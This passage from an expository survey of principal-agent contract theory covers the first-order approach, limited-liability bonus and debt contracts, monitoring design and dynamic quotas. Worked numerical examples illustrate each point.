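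Another difficulty is that the CDFC must fail once the signal becomes very precise, as Conlon (2009) points out in *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multisignal Principal-Agent Problems*. The condition therefore excludes the case in which the principal has the best information. Suppose effort lies between 0 and 1, and output almost reveals it. An agent with an effort of 0.5 will nearly always fall short of 0.6, while an agent who tosses a coin between 0 and 1 will fall short only about half the time. This violates the CDFC, which requires steady effort to give at least as good a chance of clearing any cutoff as a gamble with the same average effort.

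Jewitt's replacement asks less of the distribution and more of the contract. The distribution needs only

∫ F_aa(y, a) dy ≥ 0, with y running from the lowest output up to x, for every x.

The integral of F_aa from the lowest output up to any given output must be non-negative, so returns to effort can increase at some outputs if they diminish enough at lower ones. But the agent's utility from pay, v, must then be concave in output as well as increasing. The second derivative of expected utility from pay with respect to effort is −∫ v′F_aa dx, and a second integration by parts shows that expected utility is concave in effort. Because v′ falls as output rises, low outputs, where F_aa is positive, get the most weight.

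Two assumptions make utility concave in output. The score must be concave in output, and so must the function

ω(z) = the agent's utility at the wage where 1/u′(w) = z,

which converts the right-hand side of Holmström's formula into utility. With logarithmic utility, ω(z) = ln z, which is concave. With the repairman's utility of 2√w, it is 2z, a straight line, which just qualifies. An agent less averse to risk than this does not. If utility is a multiple of w^(3/4), ω is a multiple of z³, and utility rises faster and faster with the evidence of effort.

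The repairman's case meets all the conditions. The exponential score is linear in output, and the running total of F_aa up to x is (x²/a³)e^(−x/a), which is never negative. Effort plus noise always passes the running-total test, because the total up to x is the noise density. Stole lists gamma, Poisson and chi-squared output as other cases that satisfy Jewitt's conditions when the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning its attitude to a given money gamble doesn't change with its wealth.

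Jewitt's assumptions seem better suited than Rogerson's to most applied work, but they have received less attention. Kirkegaard reports that most textbooks prove Rogerson's theorem and that, according to Conlon, none states Jewitt's. One reason may be that Jewitt's original proof relied on an unpublished working paper, and the full version came out only in 2009.

Another reason is that the running total has to be checked at every output, and the check has no obvious economic meaning. Chade and Swinkels (2020), in *The no-upward-crossing condition, comparative statics, and the moral-hazard problem*, reduce it to one comparison. They assume that extra effort at high effort levels matters relatively more for high outputs. Getting a sedentary person to take walks, for instance, mostly changes the chance of covering one mile in half an hour, while getting a regular walker to jog changes the chance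 of covering three. They know of no family in common economic use that violates this. If the agent's utility is concave in output, it is then enough that

(E[x | a])″/(E[x | a])′ < c″(a)/c′(a),

or in other words that average output is less convex in effort than the cost is. For the repairman the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/a.

### Two families that satisfy both conditions

LiCalzi and Spaeter (2003), in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, defended Rogerson's conditions by constructing distributions that satisfy them. Until then, Matthews's was the only nontrivial example they knew of. Output in both their families runs from 0 to 1, which they can stretch to any finite interval. The first is

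F(x, a) = x + β(x)γ(a),

where β is positive and concave, vanishes at both ends and has a slope between −1 and 1, while γ is decreasing and convex in effort and stays between −1 and 1. The CDFC holds because F is a convex function of effort multiplied by something positive. With β(x) = x − x² and γ(a) = 1/(a + 1), for example, zero effort gives an average output of 1/3, and unlimited effort would bring it to 1/2.

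Every density in this family either always rises or always falls with output, as in Matthews's example, although one would usually expect middling outputs to be the most likely. Kirkegaard observes that effort and output enter F separately, so the family is a case of the existing spanning condition. His repaired version of the first-order approach works for this family even without the restrictions on β and γ.

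The second family is richer:

F(x, a) = δ(x) e^(β(x)γ(a)).

Here δ is concave and rises from 0 to 1; β is negative, increasing and convex, and reaches 0 at the top output; and γ is positive, increasing and concave. The simplest member is F(x, a) = x e^(a(x−1)). Replacing δ(x) = x with δ(x) = 1.4x − 0.4x³ gives a density with a single peak. At an effort of 0.5, the density rises from 0.85 at the lowest output to 1.11 near the middle, then falls to 0.70 at the top. Other choices of δ put most of the probability at the two ends.

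LiCalzi and Spaeter conclude that the failure of the standard distributions shows only that the two properties are hard to satisfy together. This answers the charge that the conditions force output into an unnatural shape. It is less useful to an economist who has reason to think that output is normal or exponential. Conlon's point about accurate signals also applies to these families as much as to any other.

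### Several signals

Two inspections are enough to produce the failure with several signals. Suppose the agent passes each one independently with probability a, his effort. Each inspection alone has the MLRP and just satisfies the CDFC, because the chance of failing, 1 − a, is linear in effort. With one inspection, any bonus for passing gives an expected reward that is also linear in effort. With two, the principal might pay a bonus only for passing both, which happens with probability a², so the expected reward has increasing returns to effort. Pay never falls as either result improves, but ruling out small changes in effort no longer rules out large ones.

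Whether the principal would want such a contract depends on the agent's attitude to risk. The scores of independent signals add up, so at an intended effort of 1/2 the total score is −4 after no passes, 0 after one pass and 4 after two. The table shows the agent's utility from pay under Holmström's formula with λ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

| Utility function | No pass | One pass | Two passes | Expected utility from pay, as effort rises |
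|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln w | −1.61 | 0 | 0.59 | concave |
| 2√w | 0.40 | 2.00 | 3.60 | linear |
| (4/3)w^(3/4) | 0.01 | 1.33 | 7.78 | convex |

For the least risk-averse agent, the second pass is worth almost five times as much as the first. If the marginal cost of effort is constant, an effort of 1/2 satisfies the first-order condition but is the agent's worst choice, and the agent would rather pass everything or do nothing.

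In 1994 Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné extended Rogerson's theorem to many signals with a generalised version of the CDFC, and Conlon later relaxed those assumptions. Conlon's condition concerns sets of results that a result never leaves when any of its signals improves, such as "at least one pass" or "two passes". The probability of landing in each such set must be concave in effort. The agent's expected utility is then concave under every contract in which pay rises with every signal, by the same pile-of-bonuses argument as before. The condition is very strong. The two inspections already violate it, and it must fail with enough independent signals of the same kind, for the reason that the CDFC fails when a single signal is too accurate.

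Conlon also generalised Jewitt's approach by returning to the older way of writing the model, with a random state of nature. If every signal is concave in effort in each state, and utility is increasing and jointly concave in the signals, then expected utility is concave in effort. The proof is simple, but the condition on the signals depends on what would have happened in the same state with different effort, which distributions alone do not determine. Kirkegaard shows that no condition on F can replace this condition.

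His own treatment, Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, explains why all these results look alike. Fix the intended effort a*, and imagine a second agent for whom the distribution and the cost of effort follow their tangent lines at a*:

F_L(x, a) = F(x, a*) + (a − a*)F_a(x, a*),

with cost treated likewise. If the contract deters small changes in effort, the slope at a* is zero, so this imaginary agent gets the same expected utility from every effort. The real agent gets that same amount at a*. It will therefore stay at a* if, at each other effort, it would do at least as well in the imaginary problem as in the real one. Since a convex cost is never below its tangent line, the only remaining question is whether the agent prefers to draw output from F_L or from F, and economists have a well-developed theory for comparing gambles.

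In Rogerson's case, F is convex in effort, so it is never below its tangent line. F_L then has first-order stochastic dominance over F, and every agent whose pay rises with output prefers F_L. Jewitt's running-total condition gives second-order dominance, a weaker ranking that guarantees agreement only among agents who like more output and dislike risk in it, so he also needs utility to be concave in output. Kirkegaard's 2012 paper adds that neither condition on the distribution can be weakened if the shortcut has to work at every intended effort and we know only that pay rises with output (for Rogerson's condition) or that utility is rising and concave in output (for Jewitt's). But for a single intended effort, if pay rises with output, F only has to stay on or above its tangent line at that effort, for every output. This is why the shortcut works for an effort of 1/2 in Kirkegaard's example,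 although returns to effort are increasing at low effort.

With several signals, first-order dominance has several versions, and Conlon had generalised the most demanding one. Kirkegaard instead requires that the joint probability of every signal being at or below given levels be convex in effort. For the two inspections, the chance of failing both is (1 − a)², which is convex. In return, the signals must be substitutes in determining pay, so that good news from one adds less when the other is good too. For independent signals with the MLRP, this depends only on the agent's utility function. With n signals, the first n derivatives of ω must alternate in sign, starting with a positive one. Logarithmic utility, the square root and constant absolute risk aversion all meet this condition for any number of signals, but the agent with utility w^(3/4) fails it at the second derivative.

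So if each independent signal satisfies Rogerson's conditions, the first-order approach remains valid however many signals the principal adds. A similar result holds for Jewitt's conditions, with twice as many derivatives to check. These results fill a gap in the proof of Holmström's informativeness principle, which assumed that the approach was valid both before and after the principal obtained the new signal. Kirkegaard also found that a new signal can move the second-best effort further from the first best. The signal makes every effort level cheaper to induce, but it may save more at some levels than at others, and the principal shifts toward the levels where it saves more.

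### Normal output and the floor on pay

The normal distribution fails the CDFC and all the multi-signal conditions built on it. It satisfies Jewitt's condition on the distribution, but with normal output the principal has no best contract unless there is a floor on pay. Jewitt's argument also requires the agent's utility to be concave in output, and a floor rules this out because utility is flat where the floor binds and rises beyond it.

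Jung, Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models*, do not require the agent's expected utility to be concave in effort, because the first-order approach needs only that it be highest at the intended effort. They find a second contract, the proxy, under which the agent clearly chooses that effort. They then show that the contract from Holmström's formula gives the agent the same expected utility as the proxy at the intended effort and less at every other effort. Their conditions allow normally distributed output, a binding floor on pay, and even an agent for whom ω is convex.

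## Limited liability and bonuses for passing a cutoff, 1990 to 2022

Holmström's formula spreads pay over many outputs because a risk-averse agent dislikes large swings in income, which a risk-neutral agent does not mind. The principal could reach the first best by selling a risk-neutral agent the enterprise for a fixed fee, but the agent would have to pay the fee even when output is low. An employee without savings or an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money cannot do that. When pay cannot fall below zero, the cheapest contract puts as much of it as possible on the outputs that are the best evidence of effort. Under the MLRP these are the highest outputs, so the contract is a bonus for passing a cutoff.

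### Paying where the evidence is strongest

Suppose there are two effort levels. Low effort costs the agent nothing, high effort costs c, and the agent's reservation utility is zero. The agent then always accepts the contract, because it can shirk for free and never has to pay anything. The principal minimises

∫ w(x) f_H(x) dx subject to ∫ w(x) [f_H(x) − f_L(x)] dx ≥ c and w(x) ≥ 0.

As in the first section, each dollar of expected pay at output x adds 1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x) units of incentive, so incentives are cheapest where the likelihood ratio is highest. A risk-neutral agent values every dollar equally, so the principal has no reason to pay for any other output.

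In the rising example of the first section, high effort raises the chance of high output from 0.2 to 0.45 and that of middling output from 0.3 to 0.35. Suppose high effort costs the agent 20. Each unit of incentive costs the principal 1.8 in expected pay through pay for high output and 7 through pay for middling output, while pay for low output weakens the incentive. The principal therefore pays 80 for high output and nothing otherwise, and expected pay is 0.45 × 80 = 36.

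If the principal could observe effort, it would pay 20. The other 16 of the expected payment is the agent's limited-liability rent. It equals the 0.2 × 80 that an agent could expect from shirking, because working must leave the agent at least as well off. The principal therefore wants high effort only if it adds more than 36 to expected output, whereas more than 20 would be enough in the first best.

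Balmaceda (2012) explains in *On the Optimality of One-size-fits-all Contracts* that when effort varies continuously, the principal responds to the rent by asking for less effort. Suppose a project succeeds with probability a and effort costs ka²/2. To induce a, the principal must pay a bonus of ka for success, or ka² on average, which is twice the cost of the effort. If success is worth V, the principal chooses a = V/(2k), half the first-best effort.

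With continuous output there may be no best contract. Suppose a machine's running time is exponential, with a mean of 1 under low effort and 2 under high effort, and the principal pays a bonus if the machine runs past k. If high effort costs the agent c, expected pay is c/(1 − e^(−k/2)). That is 1.58c for a cutoff of 2, 1.09c for a cutoff of 5 and 1.007c for a cutoff of 10, where the bonus is 149 times the cost of effort. Raising the cutoff always brings expected pay closer to the first-best cost c, but never all the way. Mirrlees's scheme uses a rare, heavy penalty, while this one uses a rare, large bonus. It works because a risk-neutral agent values the bonus at its expected value, however large and unlikely it is.

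### A cap on pay and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

The principal's own wealth limits such prizes. Let M be the most it can pay, and write w(x) = Mφ(x), where φ(x) is the fraction of the cap that it pays at output x. Let β be the average of φ under high effort and α its average under low effort. Expected pay is then Mβ, and the incentive constraint becomes

β − α ≥ c/M.

The fraction φ serves as a statistical test that credits the agent with having worked, with size α and power β. A statistician wants as much power as possible for a given size, but the principal has to pay for power, so it looks for the smallest β that leaves a large enough gap between α and β.

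The Neyman–Pearson lemma solves this problem too. It implies that, for any contract that satisfies the constraint, a likelihood-ratio test with the same power has an α at least as low. The test therefore satisfies the constraint at the same expected pay. If its α is strictly lower, the constraint has slack and the principal can cut pay. The cheapest contract therefore pays the cap wherever f_H(x)/f_L(x) is above some k and nothing wherever it is below. Under the MLRP, the ratio is above k exactly when output is above some x₀.

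The table shows the cheapest contract in the rising example for different caps.

| Cap on pay | Pay for low, middling, high output | Expected pay | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 80 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
| 75 | 0, 25, 75 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 66.7 | 0, 66.7, 66.7 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

With a cap of 75, the bonus for high output provides only 18.75 of the required 20. The principal gets the remaining 1.25 by paying 25, a third of the cap, for middling output. A statistician testing a hypothesis with discrete data would randomize at the same outcome. With continuous output, the principal could use a threshold scheme with no intermediate payment.

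A cap below 66.7 makes high effort impossible to induce. Only middling and high output are evidence of high effort, and their combined probability is 0.3 higher under high effort, so the bonus has to be at least 20/0.3. *Delegated Classification* (2023) shows that the contract with the smallest possible cap always has this form, paying one sum for every output that is at least as likely under high effort as under low effort. The paper proves this without the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then derives the lemma from it for finitely many outcomes.

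The result is different in the humped example, where middling output is the best evidence of high effort. With the same effort cost of 20, the cheapest contract pays 133 for middling output only, and expected pay is 60. Paying only for high output would require a bonus of 400, because high effort raises the chance of high output by just 0.05, and expected pay would be 100. A bonus of 100 for middling output or better has an expected cost of 70. This is the best contract that uses a cutoff on output, and it costs a sixth more than the cheapest contract.

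### From one signal to a bonus

Kim (1997), in *Limited Liability and Bonus Contracts*, showed that a bonus contract is the most efficient form when both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has limited liability, and found the exact condition for it to reach the first best. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, worked out the contract for continuous effort and any finite set of signals, such as inspection results.

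Let h(a) be the probability of the signal with the highest score. The cheapest contract pays a fixed sum T, plus a bonus for that signal of

c′(a)/h′(a).

If the agent can lose at most L, then T is the higher of −L and the lowest value the agent will accept. Expected pay is the larger of c(a) and c′(a)h(a)/h′(a) − L. When c(a) is larger, the principal reaches the first best. In the three-outcome example, expected pay would fall from 36 to 20 if the agent could post a bond of 16 and risk losing it.

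Demougin and Fluet illustrate the contract with an agent who faces n independent checks. Under their conditions, the agent earns the bonus only by passing all of them. Suppose the chance of passing each check is the fourth root of effort, effort a costs the agent 100a², and the principal wants an effort of 0.4, which costs the agent 16.

| Number of checks | Chance of passing all | Bonus | Expected pay |
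|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 161 | 128 |
| 2 | 63% | 101 | 64 |
| 4 | 40% | 80 | 32 |

Each doubling of the number of checks halves expected pay, because the probability of a clean record becomes twice as sensitive to effort in percentage terms. Demougin and Fluet point out that if each check is easy for a diligent agent to pass, the agent will seldom lose the bonus.

The method requires diminishing returns to effort only in the chance of the rewarded signal, whereas the CDFC requires them at every cutoff. Expected pay is T plus the bonus times h(a), so if h is concave, the agent has no reason to prefer a distant effort level. A bonus for passing both of the previous section's inspections does not meet this condition.

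In Demougin and Fluet's model, when the MLRP holds, the signal that earns the bonus does not depend on the effort the principal wants, the agent's cost of effort or how much the agent can lose. Without the MLRP, that signal may have to change with the effort the principal wants. In one of their examples, one signal is the best evidence when the principal wants little effort and another when it wants a lot.

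Their result also lets the principal rank any two sources of information for a given effort, because only h′/h, the highest score a source can produce, matters. If the agent is risk-averse, the whole spread of scores affects the cost of the contract, so some pairs of sources cannot be ranked.

Paul Oyer applied similar reasoning in 2000 to the quotas that employers set for sales staff. He showed that, under certain assumptions about the salesperson's preferences and the distribution of sales, the best plan is a single bonus for meeting a quota, and he found similar results when he relaxed risk neutrality. Actual quotas are usually attainable, whereas a principal with unlimited funds would reward only the very best result. A cap on pay lowers the cutoff, as in the three-outcome example, and so can effort that raises the lowest possible level of sales. These are one-period models, so they leave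 out salespeople who move orders from one month to the next to meet a quota.

### Information that the principal cannot use

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) found in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that Holmström's informativeness principle fails for these contracts. A signal that is informative about effort may be worthless to the principal, who can punish bad news only by cutting pay, because the agent already earns nothing at most output levels.

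Suppose the principal also has the supervisor's report from the section on Holmström's formula. In the three-outcome example with a risk-neutral agent, the principal now pays 118 for high output with a good report and nothing otherwise. Expected pay falls from 36 to 31.8. The principal gets this entire saving even if the supervisor visits only after high output, and a visit after low output adds nothing. For the risk-averse agent in that earlier section, visits after low output alone provided 80% of the benefit.

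The failure comes from the binding floor on pay, so it can also occur when the agent is risk-averse. Chaigneau and colleagues give an example in which an agent with square-root utility earns nothing after low output, whatever the value of an informative signal.

If the principal cannot pay out more than output, information also has no use above the cutoff, where the agent already receives all the output and a favourable report cannot raise the agent's pay. A signal then has value only if it changes the likelihood ratio at the cutoff. Chaigneau and colleagues use this result to question a common criticism of executive pay, that boards reward and punish managers for luck. Studies of pay for luck typically look at very good or very bad outcomes, such as those that follow a jump in the oil price. After a catastrophe, a manager may earn nothing whether the cause was shirking or an industry slump,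 so learning the cause would not change the payment.

### Live-or-die contracts and debt

In corporate finance, the agent is often an entrepreneur and the principal an investor who puts up an amount I. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, studied this case with both sides risk-neutral. The project yields a nonnegative profit x. The entrepreneur receives w(x) and the investor receives the rest. Neither can receive less than zero, so w(x) lies between 0 and x. The entrepreneur designs the contract, and the investor has to break even.

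With a multiplier μ on the condition that a small change in effort does not help the entrepreneur, and a multiplier λ on the investor's break-even condition, the objective is

∫ w f dx − c(a) + μ[∫ w f_a dx − c′(a)] + λ[∫ (x − w) f dx − I].

Pay at profit x enters only through the term

w(x) f(x, a) [1 + μ s(x, a) − λ],

where s is the score. This is linear in w(x), so the solution goes to one extreme or the other. If the bracket is positive, the entrepreneur gets the whole profit, and if it is negative the investor does. When μ is positive, the MLRP makes the bracket rise with profit. There is then a single cutoff, with everything going to the investor below it and to the entrepreneur above it. Economists call this a live-or-die contract. It is a threshold scheme in which the cap on pay is the profit itself.

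The jump at the cutoff gives both the entrepreneur and the investor a reason to manipulate profit. Suppose the cutoff is 441 and the entrepreneur sees that profit will be 440, which would leave the entrepreneur with nothing. By borrowing 2 from a friend, the entrepreneur could report a profit of 442 and keep 440 after repaying the loan. If true profit were 442, the investor would get nothing, but could collect 440 by destroying 2 units of profit.

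Innes therefore also required that the investor's return, x − w(x), never fall as profit rises. Because the entrepreneur's pay must never fall either, each extra unit of profit raises that pay by between zero and one unit.

To see what this does to the contract, divide the entrepreneur's pay into thin slices, where the slice at z pays one unit if profit exceeds z. The contract can include each slice at most once. With two effort levels, the slice at z costs 1 − F_H(z) on average and adds F_L(z) − F_H(z) to the incentive to work. The incentive per unit of cost is

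1 − [1 − F_L(z)]/[1 − F_H(z)].

Under the MLRP this rises with z, so the highest slices are the best value, and the entrepreneur should receive all slices above some level z* and none below it. The entrepreneur is then paid max{x − z*, 0}, and the investor gets min{x, z*}. The investor holds debt with a face value of z*, and the entrepreneur in effect holds a call option on the project.

For example, suppose profit is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 200 if the entrepreneur works and 100 if not, and work costs the entrepreneur 64. For each of three types of contract, the table shows the cheapest one that induces work.

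| Contract | The entrepreneur receives | Expected pay | Investor's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-or-die | All profit, if it exceeds 441 | 71 | 129 |
| Debt | Any profit above 183 | 80 | 120 |
| Share | 64% of profit | 128 | 72 |

An investor who must invest 110 would accept the debt contract but not the share contract. The share contract pays the entrepreneur a lot from profits that would probably have come without any work. The debt contract pays the entrepreneur only from the part of profit that work makes much more likely. Under it, the entrepreneur has a 40% chance of earning something by working and a 16% chance otherwise.

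The requirement that rules out live-or-die contracts is based on an informal story about loans and sabotage, neither of which is in the model. If a principal can check that results are genuine and cannot destroy them, the argument for debt no longer holds, and the contract with a jump in pay is again the cheapest. This may be part of why lenders use debt while employers often pay bonuses for passing a cutoff, but the models do not test this explanation.

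### The critical ratio

The argument from slices uses only the probability that output exceeds each level z under the two efforts, not the likelihood ratio at a single output. The incentive per unit of cost rises with z whenever the ratio of this probability under higher effort to that under lower effort does. This condition is the hazard-rate order, which the MLRP implies but which can hold without it. Poblete and Spulber (2012) built a general theory on this observation in *The form of incentive contracts*.

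They write profit as a function Π(θ, a) of a random state θ and effort a, and define the critical ratio as

[f(θ)/(1 − F(θ))] × [Π_a(θ, a)/Π_θ(θ, a)],

where f and F now describe the state. The first factor is the hazard rate of the state. The second compares how much profit responds to effort with how much it responds to luck. The product measures the benefit of making pay slightly steeper at that state, which is the added incentive, against its cost, which is higher pay at every better state. Stated in terms of the distribution of profit, the ratio is −F_a(x, a)/[1 − F(x, a)]. This is the average score of all profits above x, which explains why a rising score is enough to make it rise.

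If the critical ratio rises with the state, the best contract is debt. Suppose profit is effort times luck, Π = θa, and luck is exponential with mean 1. The hazard rate is 1 and the ratio's second factor is θ/a, so the ratio rises with θ and debt is best. An applied economist who knows how effort and luck combine can check the condition without working out the distribution of profit.

The proof starts from any contract that meets the limits on pay and replaces it with a debt contract that gives the entrepreneur the same expected pay at the current effort. The debt contract shifts pay toward high profits, where a dollar of expected pay gives the most incentive, so the entrepreneur works harder. The entrepreneur cannot be worse off, since the old effort with the old expected pay is still available. The investor gains because profit tends to be higher and the investor's return never falls with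 profit. The proof does not need the CDFC because it directly compares the entrepreneur's choices under the two contracts.

The cheapest contract can be a debt even without the MLRP, as in the dipped example of the first section, which has only the weaker hazard-rate order. If the outputs are worth 0, 100 and 200 and high effort costs 20, the cheapest contract that meets the limits pays the entrepreneur 50 for high output and nothing otherwise. This is a debt of 150, and expected pay is 25.

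If the critical ratio falls with the state, the best contract is a capped bonus, min{x, R}. The agent keeps everything up to R and the principal takes the rest. The best contract is a capped bonus in the humped example, which lacks the hazard-rate order. With outputs worth 0, 100 and 200 and an effort cost of 20, the cheapest contract within the limits pays 100 for either middling or high output, and expected pay is 70. The cheapest debt contract has a face value of 25 and expected pay of 77.5. Poblete and Spulber expect capped bonuses where effort and luck are substitutes, meaning that effort matters most in bad conditions.

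The ratio can also be constant, for instance if effort affects only whether the project succeeds and not how much it earns when it does. Every contract that induces the same effort and pays the same at the lowest outcome then costs the same, so debt, shares and bonuses are equally good. Poblete and Spulber regard a constant ratio as rare and a rising ratio as usual. They assume that effort does not change the lowest possible profit, which excludes the model in which the outcome is effort plus noise.

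Investors usually know less than the entrepreneur about both the project and the entrepreneur's effort. Investors and employers often offer only one contract, although economic theory would suggest a menu from which good and bad entrepreneurs choose differently. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, give conditions under which a single contract is best. The main condition, which holds under Grossman and Hart's spanning condition, is that all agents agree on which contracts give stronger incentives.

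If the principal withdraws every contract in a menu except the one with the strongest incentives, everyone still takes part, because under limited liability no one can lose by accepting. Agents then work at least as hard as before. For any given effort they also earn no more, since each had been choosing the contract that paid best. Both effects benefit the principal. If the MLRP also holds and the principal's return is not allowed to fall as output rises, the single contract is debt. Balmaceda reaches a similar result, under different assumptions, for employees who know their own ability. The employer offers everyone the same bonus for the top result, and the more able work harder for it.

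### Risk-averse agents: a floor, then rising pay

A risk-averse agent brings back the reason for spreading pay. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, put a floor of zero into Holmström's model and assumed the MLRP. The agent also has outside wealth W. Pay is zero until output reaches a cutoff. Above it, pay follows

1/u′(W + w(x)) = λ + μ s(x, a),

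and rises with output, usually along a curve. Nothing jumps at the cutoff.

In one special case the contract is an ordinary stock option. If utility is logarithmic, 1/u′ is W + w. If output is also normally distributed, the score is linear in output, so pay rises linearly with output above the cutoff. Chaigneau and colleagues describe these conditions, which also include a sufficiently convex cost of effort, as the first set under which options are the best contract for a risk-averse manager.

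They use the model to examine how firms adjust pay for additional signals, such as accounting profit. They cite a 2018 study which found that 70% of large American firms grant executives shares or options whose number depends on meeting a performance target, and that 86% of those firms use at least one accounting target. In the logarithmic-normal case, suppose a signal j has a score of its own, r_j, and that output after signal j is normal with mean m_j and standard deviation σ_j. Write m_j′ for the effect of effort on the mean. Pay is then

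max{0, λ − W + μr_j + μm_j′(x − m_j)/σ_j²}.

The number of options is the slope, μm_j′/σ_j², which depends only on how precisely output measures effort. News that the manager did well changes r_j, and news that the whole industry had a bad year changes m_j. Both kinds of news affect only the strike price, the output at which pay starts. Firms commonly keep the strike price fixed and change the number of options instead.

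The strike price is

m_j + (W − λ − μr_j)σ_j²/(μm_j′),

so greater precision moves it towards average output, from whichever side it started. Bad news about the manager can even go with a lower strike price. A growing number of competitors may suggest that the manager failed to keep rivals out, but it also lowers the output that a diligent manager can expect, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

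A floor on pay may change the contract even if the contract never pays the floor. In their 2008 work on bounded payments with Ian Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels show that if the effort is fixed and the floor raises the principal's cost, the principal will pay exactly the floor over some range of outputs. But a principal who can also change the effort may switch to one for which the best contract pays more than the floor at every output. This cannot happen if the cost of inducing effort in the standard model without bounds is convex.

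### A single bonus from designed monitoring

A risk-averse agent may still face a single bonus if the principal chooses what evidence to collect. In the standard model the evidence is given, and a single bonus is best only if the likelihood ratio takes exactly two values. Georgiadis and Szentes (2018), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, show that a principal who pays for evidence will often collect it so that the ratio takes only two values.

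In their model, the principal watches a process that drifts upwards at a rate equal to the agent's effort and fluctuates at random. Watching costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and the principal commits in advance to a rule for when to stop and what to pay. Pay cannot fall below a minimum wage. If the principal wants effort a* and stops at time t with the process at X, pay depends on the path only through the score X − a*t, the difference between X and its expected value under that effort.

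The principal can produce any distribution of scores with mean zero and finite variance by choosing when to stop, and the average time this takes equals the variance. The principal therefore chooses a distribution of scores, at a cost equal to its variance, and a wage for each score.

In the solution, the principal stops watching as soon as the score reaches either a lower or an upper barrier. It pays the minimum wage at the lower barrier and the minimum plus a bonus at the upper one. The principal keeps watching while the score is between the barriers, because stopping there would mean having paid for monitoring that produced evidence too weak to justify a reward.

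For example, let utility be logarithmic, the minimum wage 1, the cost of watching 1 per unit of time and the marginal cost of effort 1. Assume that the cost of effort rises steeply enough for the first-order approach to be valid. The best barriers are then at −0.54 and 2.87. The principal usually soon stops watching at the lower barrier, and pays the agent 8.9 in the 16% of cases where the score reaches the upper one. The total cost is 3.82, including 1.56 for watching. If the principal had to watch for a fixed time, the scores would be normal, every score above a cutoff would earn a different wage, and the lowest possible total cost would be 4.73.

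Like the contract that Chaigneau and colleagues found, the fixed-time contract has a floor and then rising pay. The agent is risk-averse in both results, so the difference between them comes from the evidence. Georgiadis and Szentes stress that a single bonus depends on the principal's freedom to stop at any moment in response to what it has seen. They also note that earlier derivations of single-bonus contracts, by Levin and by Palomino and Prat in 2003, relied on a risk-neutral agent.

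Their theorem holds if the function ω, which Jewitt used to convert the right side of Holmström's formula into utility, is strictly concave and its slope approaches zero at high values. Logarithmic utility and constant absolute risk aversion satisfy these conditions, as does utility of the form w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) when γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is between 1/2 and 1.

When γ is below 1/2, the principal can get arbitrarily close to paying only the minimum wage. Suppose it offers a very large bonus B and sets a lower barrier at −l and an upper barrier at H, with l tiny and H large. The chance of the bonus is about l/H and the average watching time is lH. The incentive is roughly l times the utility of the bonus, so l has to be roughly proportional to B^(γ−1). The expected bonus is then proportional to B^γ/H and the cost of watching to HB^(γ−1). If H is the square root of B, both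 are proportional to B^(γ−1/2), which goes to zero as B grows because γ is below 1/2. The principal almost always stops watching at once, so the contract requires a principal with unlimited funds and an agent who believes in a bonus that is almost never paid.

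## Agents who game the cutoff and the case for linear pay, 1987 to 2025

The case for a cutoff bonus assumes an agent who chooses effort once and then waits for the result. Sales staff with a monthly quota choose their effort every day, knowing how much they have already sold. Holmström describes a salesperson who has met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, and so holds back sales to get a head start on next month's bonus.

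### A quota that the agent can watch

Suppose a salesperson can make at most one sale a week, and a chance p of making it costs $500p² in effort. The employer pays $800 for two sales within four weeks. The table shows the p that a risk-neutral salesperson chooses each week.

| Sales so far | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 38% | 32% | 0% |
| One | – | 36% | 48% | 80% |
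| Two | – | – | 0% | 0% |

With one sale and one week left, the next sale earns the full $800, so the salesperson works very hard. With two sales or none, a sale in the last week earns nothing, so the salesperson makes no effort. This happens in 63% of months.

On average, the quota brings in 1.40 sales for $532 in pay. A commission of $365 per sale costs the same on average and brings in 1.46 sales, because the salesperson works equally hard every week. Effort has increasing marginal cost, so steady effort produces more than bursts of effort at the same expense.

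When the salesperson can watch progress, higher monthly sales are also no longer consistently stronger evidence of hard work, which the cutoff depended on. The MLRP holds in any single week, because harder work makes a sale more likely. Over the month, a salesperson on the quota makes no sales 26% of the time, one sale 7% of the time and two sales 66% of the time, and never more than two. Under the commission, one sale is five times as likely as under the quota, while two sales are only half as likely. The commission produces more sales on average, but the likelihood ratio of commission to quota rises, falls and rises again as the monthly total increases.

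Mirrlees's rare penalty is even more fragile. Under the contract with a cutoff 5 standard deviations below the mean, suppose half the noise occurs by mid-year and the agent sees that its luck has been average. The chance of falling below the cutoff is now so small that the penalty provides about five millionths of the incentive needed. If the marginal cost of effort does not change, the agent can cut output by 1.4 standard deviations before the penalty again provides enough incentive to prevent further cuts.

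### Constant incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, studied which contract is best when the agent can respond to its own progress. In the simplest version, the agent makes one sale or none in each period, chooses its effort after seeing all earlier results, and is paid at the end. The principal can base pay on the full history, including the order of the sales.

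The agent's utility from money m and effort e is −exp[−r(m − c(e))], where r measures risk aversion and c(e) is the cost of effort in money. Money already earned multiplies all future utility by a constant, so it does not change how the agent ranks its choices. In the last period, the principal therefore faces the same problem whatever has happened before, and the solution is a base payment plus a fixed bonus for a sale. The same reasoning applies to the next-to-last period, and so on back to the first. Adding up the periods gives a salary plus a commission on total sales, regardless of when the sales occur.

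If each period can have N different outcomes, pay is linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, which is a weaker result than pay that is linear in revenue. Suppose each month's output is low, middling or high. The contract attaches a fixed payment to each kind of month, and these payments still depend on what each output level indicates about effort. A high month may be worth twice as much as a middling one to the principal without earning the agent twice as much. The MLRP therefore plays the same role within each month as it does in a one-period contract.

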